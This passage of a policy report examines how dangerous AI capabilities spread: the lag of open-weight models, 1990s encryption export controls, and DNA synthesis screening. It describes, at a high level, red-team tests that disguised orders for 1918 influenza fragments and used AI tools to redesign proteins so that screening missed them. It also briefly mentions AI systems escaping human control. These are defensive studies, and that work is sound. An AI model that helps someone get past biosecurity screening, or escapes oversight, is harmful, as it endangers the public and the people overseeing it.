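Even so, some open-weight developers have caught up far sooner than the formula predicts. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 took ten times as much computation as DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that followed it. If the computation needed to match a model falls 3.9-fold a year, a tenfold gap should take 1.7 years to close. But R1 passed one threshold only 4.3 months after o1's preview version became the first model to reach it.

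Followers can learn from the leader in ways that the formula leaves out. Once they know that an approach works, they can focus on copying it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Followers can also train on the leader's outputs (distillation), which Epoch AI guesses may reduce the computation they need several-fold. The formula therefore suits an isolated group better than a skilled company that studies every new release.

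### Will cheap models catch up with the best?

Pilz, Heim and Brown expect big spenders to keep their lead unless they run into a ceiling or steeply diminishing returns. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that returns are already diminishing fast enough to erode it. Their argument concerns loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Loss falls as training computation C rises:

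L = A × C^(−α) + L₀

L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of computation can remove. With the reported value of α, 0.155, ten times as much computation removes about 30% of the rest. The next tenfold increase removes about 30% of what is then left, so each step takes more computation and reduces the loss by less.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a leader that multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. Both benefit from chips that improve 1.4-fold a year and training methods that improve 2.8-fold. The meek developer's effective computation therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year and the leader's about 14-fold. If both start from C₀, the difference in their losses after t years is

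ΔL = A × C₀^(−α) × (3.9^(−αt) − 14^(−αt))

Both terms in the brackets shrink towards zero. The gap grows at first because the leader's term shrinks faster, then closes as the meek developer's term also becomes small. With these figures, the gap peaks after about 3.3 years. With an older estimate of α, 0.057, it peaks after nine or ten years, so the argument is a much better guide to whether the gap will close than to when it will.

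People who only want to run a model may catch up sooner, since Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls by a factor of nine each year. Their evidence from real models is mixed. On one broad test of knowledge and reasoning, models in a fixed price range closed much of their gap to the best models, but when the researchers compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap seemed constant or growing.

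A small difference in loss may still matter a great deal in use. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *Meek Models* by the same three researchers and others, shows that convergence depends on what people measure. Any score with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, must eventually converge. A score without a limit converges only if it grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation.

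A leading model's advantage can shrink on one measure and persist on another. Suppose a job consists of many steps, and one mistake ruins it. A cheap model that errs once in 100 steps has an even chance of finishing a job of 69 steps, while a leading model that errs once in 1,000 steps has the same chance of finishing one of 693. If both then become ten times more reliable, the difference between their error rates shrinks from 0.9 percentage points to 0.09, but the leading model can still take on jobs ten times as long.

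The right measure depends on the danger. If a model can reliably guide a novice through a known procedure, a better model may add little, and cheap models will eventually be good enough. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that in such cases restrictions on chips can delay a rival but can't hold it back permanently. When an attacker faces active defenders, however, a stronger model may keep its advantage. In chess, for example, an engine on a cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion but would still lose to a stronger engine.

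Epoch AI doubts that developers with a tenth of the leaders' computation can catch up, because the leaders can run more experiments, pay researchers more and increasingly use their own models to speed up research. Its doubt is about the next few years, whereas *Meek Models* predicts convergence in the long run, so both could be right. The measured lag of open-weight models has so far stayed at a few months, which doesn't settle the question. Both accept that developers with modest budgets will improve every year, and a government worried about a fixed level of capability has to plan for that.

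### Using the lag to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, starts from the same fact in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She is replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous models from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and adding safeguards. She accepts that each measure may have a place, but thinks stopping the spread indefinitely is the wrong goal.

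On this argument, a policy aimed at the frontier can concentrate on the few organisations able to train the most advanced models. But a policy aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more people every year as the capability gets cheaper. Toner compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps falling. Inspectors could start by monitoring large stockpiles, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

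Toner proposes treating the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Preparing for cyberattacks could mean helping power and water utilities improve their security, building the newest models into defensive software, and planning for recovery. For biological attacks, it could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring disease, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. Toner offers these as examples and claims no expertise in either field.

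Governments and developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of a dangerous capability or by forecasting the capability earlier. Suppose an open-weight equivalent appears four months after a closed model, and officials need a month to decide what to do. If they learn of the capability when the closed model comes out, they have three months left to carry out their decision. If tests on earlier models let them predict the capability six months before the closed model's release, they have nine months. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to doing so.

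The buffer may still be too short, as Toner acknowledges. A software company can fix a known flaw within a few months, but a water utility can't replace all its old equipment in that time, and a new vaccine may take years. Someone might also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving almost no warning. If AI advances so quickly that several threats arrive at once, Toner doesn't "particularly like our chances".

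Defenders may also fail to use the time they have. They can't prepare for a capability they don't know about, and Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that developers may not find every dangerous capability before release. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, therefore want leading developers to share what they learn with governments during what they call the "critical period". Someone then has to pay for the defensive work and carry it out. A reader commenting on Toner's post adds that defenders don't automatically benefit from having the better model, because they have to prepare to use it.

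Some threats might defeat even well-prepared defenders. Pilz, Heim and Brown suggest that a very good protein model may not readily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. Each extra month before the capability spreads then matters more, as does restricting the materials an attacker needs. Toner's argument shows that controlling the models indefinitely would be burdensome and would probably fail, but it does not show that adaptation would succeed.

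Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control. Toner finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when questioned, want something modest, such as holding back open releases of new capabilities for a year or two. Toner favours limited delays too. But given the lags measured in 2026, a delay of a year or two would be several times longer than the head start defenders were getting, and every developer close to the frontier would have to comply with it.

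## Encryption software and US export controls

For most of the 1990s, the United States tried to keep strong encryption software from spreading abroad, though anyone with a home computer could use it. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and American law treated strong encryption as a munition. The government lifted most of the controls in January 2000. By then, people all over the world could download strong encryption, but the browsers American companies shipped abroad usually had a weakened version.

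### Encryption as a munition

An encryption key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys that an attacker who knows no shortcut has to try. Until 1996 the State Department's Munitions List covered encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, and exporters of such products needed a licence. A State Department official, quoted in the federal appeals court ruling *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (9th Cir. 1999), said that if these products spread, foreign intelligence targets could more easily hide information that the United States considered vital. The official was concerned about terrorists and drug smugglers as well as foreign armies.

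In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let people use strong encryption for email on home computers. Other people posted it online, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for several years and dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges, but even a conviction would not have removed the copies already in circulation.

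Companies that sold software were easier to control. Netscape offered Americans a browser with 128-bit keys and most foreign customers one with 40-bit keys. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, recovered one of these 40-bit keys in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

The Clinton administration also promoted encryption that the government could unlock. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which would scramble telephone calls with a strong algorithm from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. Two government bodies would each hold half of every chip's key and give the halves to investigators with legal authority. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T, showed that users could block this access and still use the encryption. Few people bought phones containing the chip.

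Officials then used export rules to promote the same idea. At the end of 1996, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* moved control of civilian encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration. For the next two years, companies could export products with 56-bit keys if they submitted plans to develop and sell products with "key recovery", which lets a third party obtain the key.

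### Source code in court

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short value that nobody can work backwards from. Bernstein wrote Snuffle, a program that could turn such a function into an encryption system, partly to make a political point about how arbitrary the legal line was. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to export the code, a set of instructions in English and even the academic paper describing the method. It dropped the requirement for the paper after Bernstein sued in 1995.

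The rules treated posting code on a website that foreigners could visit as an export, so publishing code online in effect required an export licence. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit held by two votes to one that this violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, and rejected the government's argument that source code loses protection because it can control a machine. The majority also objected that officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds, that no deadline applied once an application went to the president, and that applicants could not appeal to a court. The judges expressed no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

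The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling later in 1999 to rehear the case, then sent it back to the lower court after the government changed the rules, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In 2003 the lower court found that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption code on a course website. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but required a licence for the electronic version. The exemption for print left a large gap in the controls, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed volumes of PGP's source code and rebuilt the program from them. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that national security can outweigh that protection and told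 the lower court to reconsider the case under the new rules.

Neither case produced a final judgment that ended the controls. The White House announced its new policy four months after the Ninth Circuit ruled, so the threat of losing in court may have contributed to the change. Congress was also pressing for change. The sponsor of one bill told a U.S. Senate hearing that the bill would allow exports of strong encryption wherever foreign products were equally strong.

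### Evidence that encryption had already spread

Opponents of the controls argued that foreign products were already equally strong. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, a survey by Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), supplied figures supporting this argument. It found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used strong algorithms, with keys much longer than 56 bits. The researchers had also bought or downloaded many foreign products over the years and judged their average quality comparable to American ones.

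Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed coalition that opposed the controls, paid for part of the survey. The researchers found products through mailing lists and web searches, so they probably missed some, but they confirmed strong encryption in only about a fifth of those they found. The survey is good evidence that a determined buyer could get strong encryption without an American supplier, but because the researchers counted products rather than users, it doesn't show how many people had done so.

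A second piece of evidence concerned the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES), a federal standard since 1977. American officials had said that breaking one DES message would take several months on computer networks worth millions of dollars. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, set out to disprove this. In less than a year and for less than $250,000, it built a machine from a personal computer and a large array of custom chips. On July 15, 1998, the machine found the key in a public contest after searching for 56 hours at 88 billion keys a second. The previous record, set by tens of thousands of networked computers, was 39 days. In January 1999, the machine and a worldwide team of volunteers together tested 240 billion keys a second and found another key in under 23 hours (EFF 1999).

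EFF had some luck in the first contest, since 56 hours was enough to try only about a quarter of the keys. A machine that tested keys for other ciphers at the same speed would need the following times to try them all:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | about 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.6 years |
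| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²⁰ years |

The machine showed that codebreaking had become cheap, not that encryption had spread, but it still undermined the compromise of allowing 56-bit exports. If a small charity could read DES messages, a company's competitors could too, so a careful foreign buyer now had a reason to choose one of the 167 stronger products. EFF published the machine's full design only on paper because putting it on the internet might have been a crime under the export rules.

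### Did the controls fail or buy time?

Most accounts say that US export controls on encryption failed. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, says that academic publication and open-source software spread the knowledge until industry pressure ended the controls. Judged by how many people could encrypt, the controls did fail. After 1991 no authority knew who had the encryption program PGP, so nobody could have reversed its spread, and American rules could not bind a programmer in Finland or Israel.

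The controls had more effect on what people used by default. A 1996 joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, found that American software still dominated world markets and that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of general-purpose software. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign, a coalition of civil liberties groups that opposed the controls, called export controls "the most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption" in *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*.

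Defaults matter because most people never change them, and because encrypted communication requires compatible software at both ends. Someone who had installed PGP still had to write in plain text to everyone who hadn't. An intelligence agency that collected messages in bulk could therefore benefit from the controls even though anyone who wanted to could get around them.

It is hard to say how long the controls delayed the spread of strong encryption. What the agencies learned from weakly encrypted messages is secret. Cost and habit must also have slowed adoption, since most web pages still loaded without any encryption in 2015, after the rules had changed.

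The commercial costs are easier to see. A government advisory panel reported in 1998 that the German company Brokat had won half of the European internet banking market after first offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so most of the business American companies had lost the chance to win was in other products. The push for key recovery did further damage, because some foreign governments and competitors told customers that all American encryption had a back door. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold a product that sent traffic from a 40-bit browser through its own 128-bit software.

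The evidence therefore suggests that export controls delayed the spread of strong encryption among ordinary users of American software, but failed to keep it from people who took trouble to hide. This counts against the policy, because the terrorists and smugglers whom officials named as targets had more reason than most people to take that trouble.

### Weak ciphers that outlived the rules

Companies had built export-grade encryption into the protocols that protect web traffic. TLS, which secures connections to websites, still included export ciphers when engineers standardised its first version in 1999. A browser and a server begin each connection by agreeing on a cipher. Servers that had to support old export browsers kept the weak ciphers available, and many operators never turned them off.

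In March 2015 researchers from INRIA, Microsoft Research and the Spanish institute IMDEA revealed a flaw called FREAK. According to *Attack of the week* (2015) by Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, experts had stopped worrying about export ciphers because of three assumptions that proved unsafe: that modern browsers would not ask for these ciphers, that almost no servers still offered them, and that breaking a new key for every connection would be too much work. An attacker between a browser and a server could ask the server for an export-grade key, and a bug made some browsers accept it. Threatpost reported that 37% of servers still supported such keys. Many servers also reused one key for a long time, so an attacker could break it once and use it repeatedly.

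The weak keys in FREAK were 512-bit RSA keys. RSA keys must be much longer than DES keys because an attacker can break them by factoring a large number, which is far quicker than trying every key. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers broke the export-grade key of the NSA's own website for about $100. This let them insert content into the site but did not give them access to the agency's internal network.

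A similar flaw, Logjam, became public two months later. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan et al., 2019) describes how an attacker could downgrade a connection to the export-grade version of Diffie–Hellman, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key. The attack relied on many servers using the same large prime number. After a week of computation on the most common prime, the researchers could attack about 80% of the servers that still supported the export version.

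Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, concludes that the export rules weakened protocols so badly that they directly harmed people using modern encryption. Programming errors and operators who left old settings in place caused some of the harm, but without the rules there would have been no export ciphers to exploit. The weak ciphers remained on servers for 15 years after the government changed its rules.

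### What governments could still control after 2000

On January 14, 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration published *Revisions to Encryption Items*, which allowed companies to export encryption of any key length to private customers almost everywhere. Most products still needed a technical review first, but a company could begin exporting to private customers 30 days after it filed a complete request, unless the bureau objected. Products on general retail sale could also go to foreign governments. Restrictions remained on Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, and on other sanctioned parties.

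Open source code needed no review. Its publisher only had to email the bureau a copy or the web address where the code would appear, so officials knew what was in circulation but had no way to stop it. The bureau also accepted that people in sanctioned countries might download the code, and did not treat posting it as a knowing export to them.

The bureau could still restrict sales that involved a contract. Foreign governments needed licences for products that were not on retail sale. Internet and telephone companies could use any encryption product to serve the public, but needed a licence for services designed for a government, such as a private network for one of its agencies. In October 2000, another rule titled *Revisions to Encryption Items* dropped the waiting period and the distinction between private and government customers for the European Union and eight other countries. The bureau's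 *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) lists the remaining controls as review before sale, reporting after export, and licences for sales to foreign governments, militaries and "nations of concern". Its successor, the Bureau of Industry and Security, was still revising the review and reporting duties in *Encryption Export Controls* (2010).

Besides controlling exports, governments could impose requirements on the companies that carry and store messages. A 1994 US law requires telephone carriers to be able to wiretap calls, but doesn't require them to decrypt messages they hold no key for. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud storage encryption to new users in Britain after the British government reportedly ordered it to provide access. British users could still download other encryption programs, but fewer of them got strong protection by default.

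Investigators can also target the devices, because messages have to be readable at each end. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, then dropped the demand when an outside party provided a way to unlock it. Police can break into devices remotely under legal authority, a practice known as lawful hacking. In 2020 French and Dutch police did this to EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and read messages for more than two months. These methods don't reduce the number of people who can use encryption. They also cost more per person than collecting weakly encrypted traffic in bulk, so they suit investigations of particular suspects better than mass surveillance.

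### How far the comparison with model weights goes

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compared AI with cryptography because both are intangible, run on general-purpose hardware, have many legitimate uses and can protect people as well as harm them. The comparison holds for copying, since a government cannot recall a popular set of weights, just as it could not recall PGP. Rules that bind only domestic publishers also leave foreign ones free to release equivalents.

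The point about hardware is now only partly true. PGP ran on a home computer in 1991, while the leading open-weight models of 2026 mostly need servers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that one country's restrictions cannot contain weights because they are too easy to copy across borders, and proposes building safeguards into AI chips instead. That option hardly existed for encryption, and it does not cover models small enough to run on a laptop.

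Encryption software also takes far fewer resources to make than a leading AI model. A student could write Snuffle alone, and companies in dozens of countries could build products from published algorithms. Few developers can afford to train a leading model, so a government has to deal with only those few before release. This advantage may fade, though. *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that experts can take their know-how to whichever country offers the best rewards and computing power.

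It is also unclear whether the court rulings apply to weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they do not, because programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas even an expert can't read meaning from billions of numbers. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise regard sharing weights as conduct, not speech. Another essay in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models themselves have a clear claim to be speech. In 2026 EFF invoked the encryption cases against export controls on Anthropic's models. Even if weights count as speech, courts might still allow restrictions on distributing them. Rozenshtein notes that in 2001 a third appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech and still upheld a ban on distributing it.

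The largest difference between encryption software and a model that writes exploits is who gets hurt. Encryption mainly protects its users and the banks and shops they deal with. In 1996 a National Research Council committee, which included people from the intelligence agencies, concluded that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. A model that writes exploits can harm people who have never used it, so they have to defend themselves once it spreads.

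This difference also limits what governments can learn from the delay of the 1990s. Weak default encryption helped intelligence agencies because millions of people used whatever came with their browser, and strong encryption protects a message only if both the sender and the recipient have it. An attacker can use an exploit-writing model without the victim's cooperation, regardless of what everyone else has installed.

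## Gene synthesis: public sequences and screened orders

Biologists have published the genetic sequences of many dangerous viruses, and nobody can withdraw those sequences now, just as nobody could withdraw PGP. But a sequence can't infect anyone until someone turns it into physical DNA and then into a working virus. Most laboratories buy their DNA from specialised companies, which can check each order and who placed it, so governments can still control this physical step even though the sequences are public.

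### How the knowledge became public

A virus's genome is a string of chemical letters, called nucleotides, in DNA or its relative RNA. David Baltimore and Vincent Racaniello worked out the sequence of poliovirus in 1981. In 2002 three scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made live poliovirus from sequence data and commercially available DNA, and it paralysed or killed the mice they injected. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) note in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that biologists had long been able to produce the virus from copies of its genetic material. The 2002 experiment showed that they no longer needed a sample to copy. One of the three scientists, Eckard Wimmer, called it a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons "without needing the real thing".

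The 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, no longer existed in its original form when researchers pieced its genome together from the preserved tissue of victims. They published the last of the sequence in October 2005. That month, a team led by Terrence Tumpey at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that it had rebuilt the virus. A federal advisory board had reviewed the work and supported publication.

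In January 2018 the Canadian virologist David Evans and colleagues reported that they had built horsepox from synthetic DNA. Until then, specialists had thought poxviruses were too large and awkward to build. According to Epstein and colleagues, many molecular biologists could follow the procedure. Horsepox is not a regulated virus, but it is closely related to smallpox, which officially survives in only two high-security laboratories.

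Nobody can withdraw these results, but the ability to make such a virus has only partly spread, because it also takes synthetic DNA and laboratory skill. Control over synthetic DNA matters most for viruses that no longer circulate, such as smallpox and the 1918 influenza, because a pathogen that still infects people or animals has other sources.

### What a provider checks

Screening checks both the sequence and the customer. Software first looks for sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. It compares the order with databases of genetic material from regulated pathogens and toxins, and also translates the order to compare the protein that the DNA would produce. Under a protocol that five large companies announced in 2009, a human expert reviews each match and can accept the order, accept it subject to more checks on the customer,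 or reject it.

To check a customer, the company collects a name, institution and delivery address and compares the name with government lists. Anyone ordering a regulated sequence must also explain what it is for. US guidance advises companies to contact the FBI if they can't resolve a concern. Companies keep their records for eight years, which may help investigators even after an order has shipped.

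Dangerous sequences are hard to identify because related organisms share many genes, so a match may be harmless. For example, a 2004 US law against the unauthorised synthesis of smallpox covered any virus with at least 85% of the smallpox gene sequence, which arguably included the virus used in the smallpox vaccine. In 2010 the US National Academies concluded that nobody could yet predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. Screening has therefore relied mainly on lists of known threats.

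### From voluntary checks to funding conditions

Some companies began screening orders before any government asked them to. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the American company Blue Heron Biotech tested software that compared orders with the genomes of regulated pathogens. Many others screened inconsistently or not at all. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name and a London home address to order a 78-letter fragment of the smallpox genome, which has about 185,000 letters. The reporter had consulted scientists to keep the fragment as harmless as possible, but the story led to calls for regulation.

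Seven companies formed a consortium that summer, partly to lobby for sensible rules before anything went wrong. Companies then disagreed about how much checking they could afford. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed screening orders automatically, without human analysis, against a preselected list of sequences that they would keep updating. Critics said this would catch less than the methods many firms already used, and its backers dropped it within months. Both manufacturers were also among the five companies that produced a separate 2009 protocol and founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members still follow later versions of that protocol.

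In October 2010 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued voluntary guidance asking providers of double-stranded DNA to detect sequences of concern as short as 200 letters. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* describes it as the first screening guidance from any national government. HHS broadened the guidance in 2023. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* says that customers and resellers should also verify whoever receives a sequence of concern and record the transfer. Makers of benchtop synthesizers, machines that produce DNA in the customer's laboratory, should also check sequences and buyers.

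A federal advisory board had recommended in 2006 that the government tie research funding to the use of compliant sellers. The White House took that step in April 2024. Under its Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, scientists with federal life-science funding had to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from providers that followed the framework. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it. The replacement appeared on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

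CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards, test the screening services and try to get prohibited orders past them. Suppliers will have to send every order of 50 letters or more to a service that NIST has verified, check customers and report flagged orders. Scientists who buy from suppliers that don't comply risk losing their funding at once and becoming ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution.

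These requirements take full effect in October 2027. They don't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier that serves only such customers has little reason to pay for screening. NIST's work depends on available funding. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of the policy, Wang (2026) reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted whether the funding would come.

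A bill in the US Senate, S. 3741, would extend mandatory screening to the private market, and the House has a similar bill. Senator Cotton's office lists the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the Senate bill's supporters. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter for mandatory screening whose signatories include the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Manufacturers that already screen also have a commercial motive to support a law, because it would impose the same costs on competitors that don't screen.

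Other governments have mostly issued guidance or proposed laws. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reviews these efforts, and *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (The Star, 2026) covers Britain's plans.

| Jurisdiction | Position in late 2026 | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
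| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since October 2024; ministers considering a legal duty | Nobody |
| European Union | Biotech Act proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 | Nobody yet; under the proposal, every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill stalled over its provisions on genetic modification | Nobody yet |
| China | No national screening policy | Nobody, though large providers such as BGI have joined the IGSC |

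The European proposal includes penalties of up to 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. American rules could also affect companies abroad, because buyers in the United States account for 30–40% of synthetic DNA purchases and foreign providers want their business. Mehta and Hopkins think screening requirements for the US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. They assume rules for the whole US market, but the November 2026 policy covers only the federally funded part.

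### Testing the providers and their software

A 2015 report by the J. Craig Venter Institute found that most providers were following the voluntary US guidance. A later test showed that this gave little protection against someone trying to evade it. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues used simple methods to disguise orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which they placed with 38 providers with the FBI's knowledge. They reported in 2024 that 36 of the providers shipped.

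The researchers set out to defeat screening, so their result doesn't mean that 95% of providers had none. The individual fragments were also harmless and legal to sell. Esvelt helped to found SecureDNA, a free screening system, and campaigns for stricter rules, so he is not neutral. Still, the test is a better guide to what a determined buyer could obtain than a survey of company policies.

AI protein-design tools raise a different problem for the sequence check, because they can redesign a protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar but the protein may still work. Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science*. They used openly available AI tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the variants through four screening programs.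 The programs recognised the natural proteins well but missed many of the redesigned ones.

The researchers then worked with the software's makers to patch it. The patched programs caught an average of 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to keep their function. The team delayed publication until the makers had distributed the patches, so defenders used their head start as Toner recommends.

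The study was done entirely on computers, and nobody made the proteins, so it can't show how many of the undetected variants would have worked. At a miss rate of 3%, screening would let through 30 of 1,000 variants, but an attacker would still have to test those 30 in a laboratory to find out which, if any, worked.

Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, later tested four repaired programs on redesigned proteins split into shorter pieces. Two of them reliably detected pieces of only 50 letters without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. The results are encouraging, although Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, also helped lead the earlier study. He nevertheless calls for new approaches, because comparison with known threats works only while a redesigned protein still resembles the original, and designers may eventually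 produce harmful proteins that resemble no known threat.

### What weakens the control

An attacker needs only one provider that will fill the order. Emily Leproust, chief executive of Twist Bioscience, has said that the vast majority of companies are "good actors" but some are not, according to ARI's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026). The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen by 2030, and 90% of providers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests (Monrad and colleagues, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026).

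Suppose that exactly 80% of companies screen, that those companies catch 90% of dangerous orders, and that an attacker picks companies at random. Each order then has a 72% chance (0.8 × 0.9) of failing. If the attacker tries three companies, the chance that at least one fills the order is

1 − 0.72³ ≈ 0.63

and the chance that at least one notices is

1 − 0.28³ ≈ 0.98

Screening at this level would therefore be better at exposing a persistent buyer than at stopping one, if companies report what they catch and the authorities follow it up. An attacker who knew which companies don't screen could avoid exposure, so Monrad and colleagues want public disclosures to leave bad actors unsure which providers might let an order through.

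Benchtop synthesizers could let laboratories make DNA without ordering it from a provider. The new US policy requires these machines to block any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Wang reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, points out that this requirement applies only to new machines. The policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or replace the many machines that laboratories already own. Once a machine is in a laboratory, regulators face some of the difficulties they have with downloaded weights, although they can look for the machine and its maker may know who bought it.

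Falling prices also make the control harder to sustain. Synthetic DNA can cost as little as seven to nine cents a letter, according to the forum post *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* (2026). At that price, a gene of 1,000 letters costs $70 to $90, so paying an expert for an hour to review a doubtful match could use up all the company earns from the sale. Epstein and colleagues report that companies were already struggling with this in 2009. Free software such as SecureDNA has since reduced the cost of checking sequences, but people still have to investigate suspicious customers. SecureDNA compares orders with its database in encrypted form, which protects customers' designs and prevents anyone from using the database as a catalogue of dangerous sequences.

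Gronvall also warns that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without ordering it from scratch. She supports screening as one measure among several, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

### Laboratory skill and AI advice

When the US government issued its first guidance in 2010, sceptics argued that synthetic DNA added little danger because novices lacked the tacit knowledge to use it. ARI, a campaign group that favours mandatory screening, estimates that about 100,000 people worldwide can now engineer pandemic viruses. Its briefing doesn't explain the figure, and nobody has tested it. If the figure is even roughly right, almost everyone still lacks the skill, but far more people have it than any government could watch individually. AI could enlarge that group by giving novices advice they would otherwise get from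 an experienced colleague.

Models can already supply much of that advice. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, chosen because the answers are hard to look up. Expert virologists with internet access scored about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet.

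A trial in a real laboratory gave a different result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers from Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted harmless tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) and 6.6% of the internet-only group (about five).

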